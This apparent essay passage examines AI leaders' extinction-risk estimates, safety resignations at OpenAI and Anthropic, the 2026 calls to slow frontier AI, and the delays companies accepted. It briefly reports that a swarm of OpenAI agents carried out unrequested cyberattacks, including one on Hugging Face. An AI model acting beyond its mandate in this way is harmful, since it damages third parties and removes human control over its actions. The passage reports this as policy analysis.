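Between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Amodei's figure is therefore high even for the field. LeCun, who is sceptical about language models, has "zero concerns" about extinction. Among these few people, those who expected AGI soonest also worried most, as in the example of the nine founders.

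Such estimates are hard to compare because some people may assume that AGI will arrive and others may not. Someone who puts feasibility at 20% and the danger given success at 50% would report a 10% chance of disaster. Someone who puts them at 90% and 11% would report almost the same figure, despite disagreeing about both feasibility and danger. Grace and colleagues asked about both timelines and risk, but the averages for each question do not show whether people who gave early dates also gave high risks or low ones. Researchers could separate the two beliefs by asking everyone how likely a disaster would be if AGI arrived by a particular year.

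Leaders may also gain from sounding frightened. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. A warning that a product could end the world also implies that the product is powerful. But Legg and Altman gave their warnings years before either had a valuable product to advertise, and Altman gave his before his company existed. They seem to have entered the race despite their fears. Altman said he wanted someone other than Google to get there first, which fits the belief that somebody worse would otherwise win.

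### People who left over safety

People who are fully convinced that AGI is coming can still leave an AI company over safety concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Jan Leike, who had co-led its team on controlling superintelligent AI, left the following month, complaining that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety, and then joined Anthropic.

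Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, he accused both companies of rushing into self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that, in the same month, Anthropic researchers warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

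As with departing sceptics, a few such resignations can hardly change the average view at a large company, but they can change a small team's average a lot. If ten researchers who put d at 90% leave a safety team of twenty whose average was 50%, the team's average falls to 10%. The effect on safety depends on whether the company listened to the team and whether those who left have more influence outside. A worried researcher who resigns may also join another racer, as Leike did.

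### The calls for a slower pace

Many worried people stayed at frontier AI companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but did not ask their employers to slow down, because each company and country was under intense pressure not to do so alone. This is close to the problem Fudenberg and Koh describe.

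On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His two reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

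He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the evaluators would let rivals learn sooner that a company has really stopped. Publishing what each company's models can do might instead make the race more dangerous, since Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of rivals' capabilities can have that effect.

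Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. Musk was more doubtful. He said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

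Others rejected the call to slow down. Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also rejected the call, and UA.News notes that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his chips. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

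A company gives up little by supporting a slowdown for everyone if it doesn't expect one to happen. A slowdown might even save it money. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor cited by UA.News, argues that each new model costs far more than the last, so investors would find it easier to see how a laboratory could become profitable if it spent less on the race. The steps companies took alone are therefore better evidence of how much they would give up for safety.

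### What the companies gave up

OpenAI had already slowed down before Amodei's essay. It paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). In September it paused training again after further incidents with its agents. It also dropped a planned October release, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI probably lost money and time through these decisions. But they followed embarrassing failures, so they show that OpenAI would react to an accident, not that it would fall behind competitors to prevent one.

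Anthropic's delay is a better test in that respect. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment (making AI behave as people intend). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

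Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training any new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks smaller against Anthropic's own pace. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would still advance about 77% further in a year than it would have at the earlier pace.

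Outsiders also cannot verify Anthropic's dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule or could tell when pretraining began, and that Anthropic itself would decide when it was ready. The company had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks in its stock-market filing of 26 October. Tech Trenches accepts that something was delayed, since a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, but notes that Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

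Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought the delay would cost. The shares also joined a set of widely followed indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy them.

Rivals gave a mixed response. UA.News reports that within hours Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, to be raised only as companies proved their safeguards. They said OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control to build it, but did not say what should happen to a company that broke the limit. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Hassabis had supported a slower pace. Google may have trained those models before Hassabis expressed that support, and a company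 can release models quickly while slowing the research behind them.

An explicit agreement between competitors to slow down might break the laws against cartels, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be allowed. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle confirm when pretraining starts. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Extending it while a rival pulled ahead would be a much greater sacrifice than the first six weeks, and much stronger evidence that a convinced racer can also be careful.
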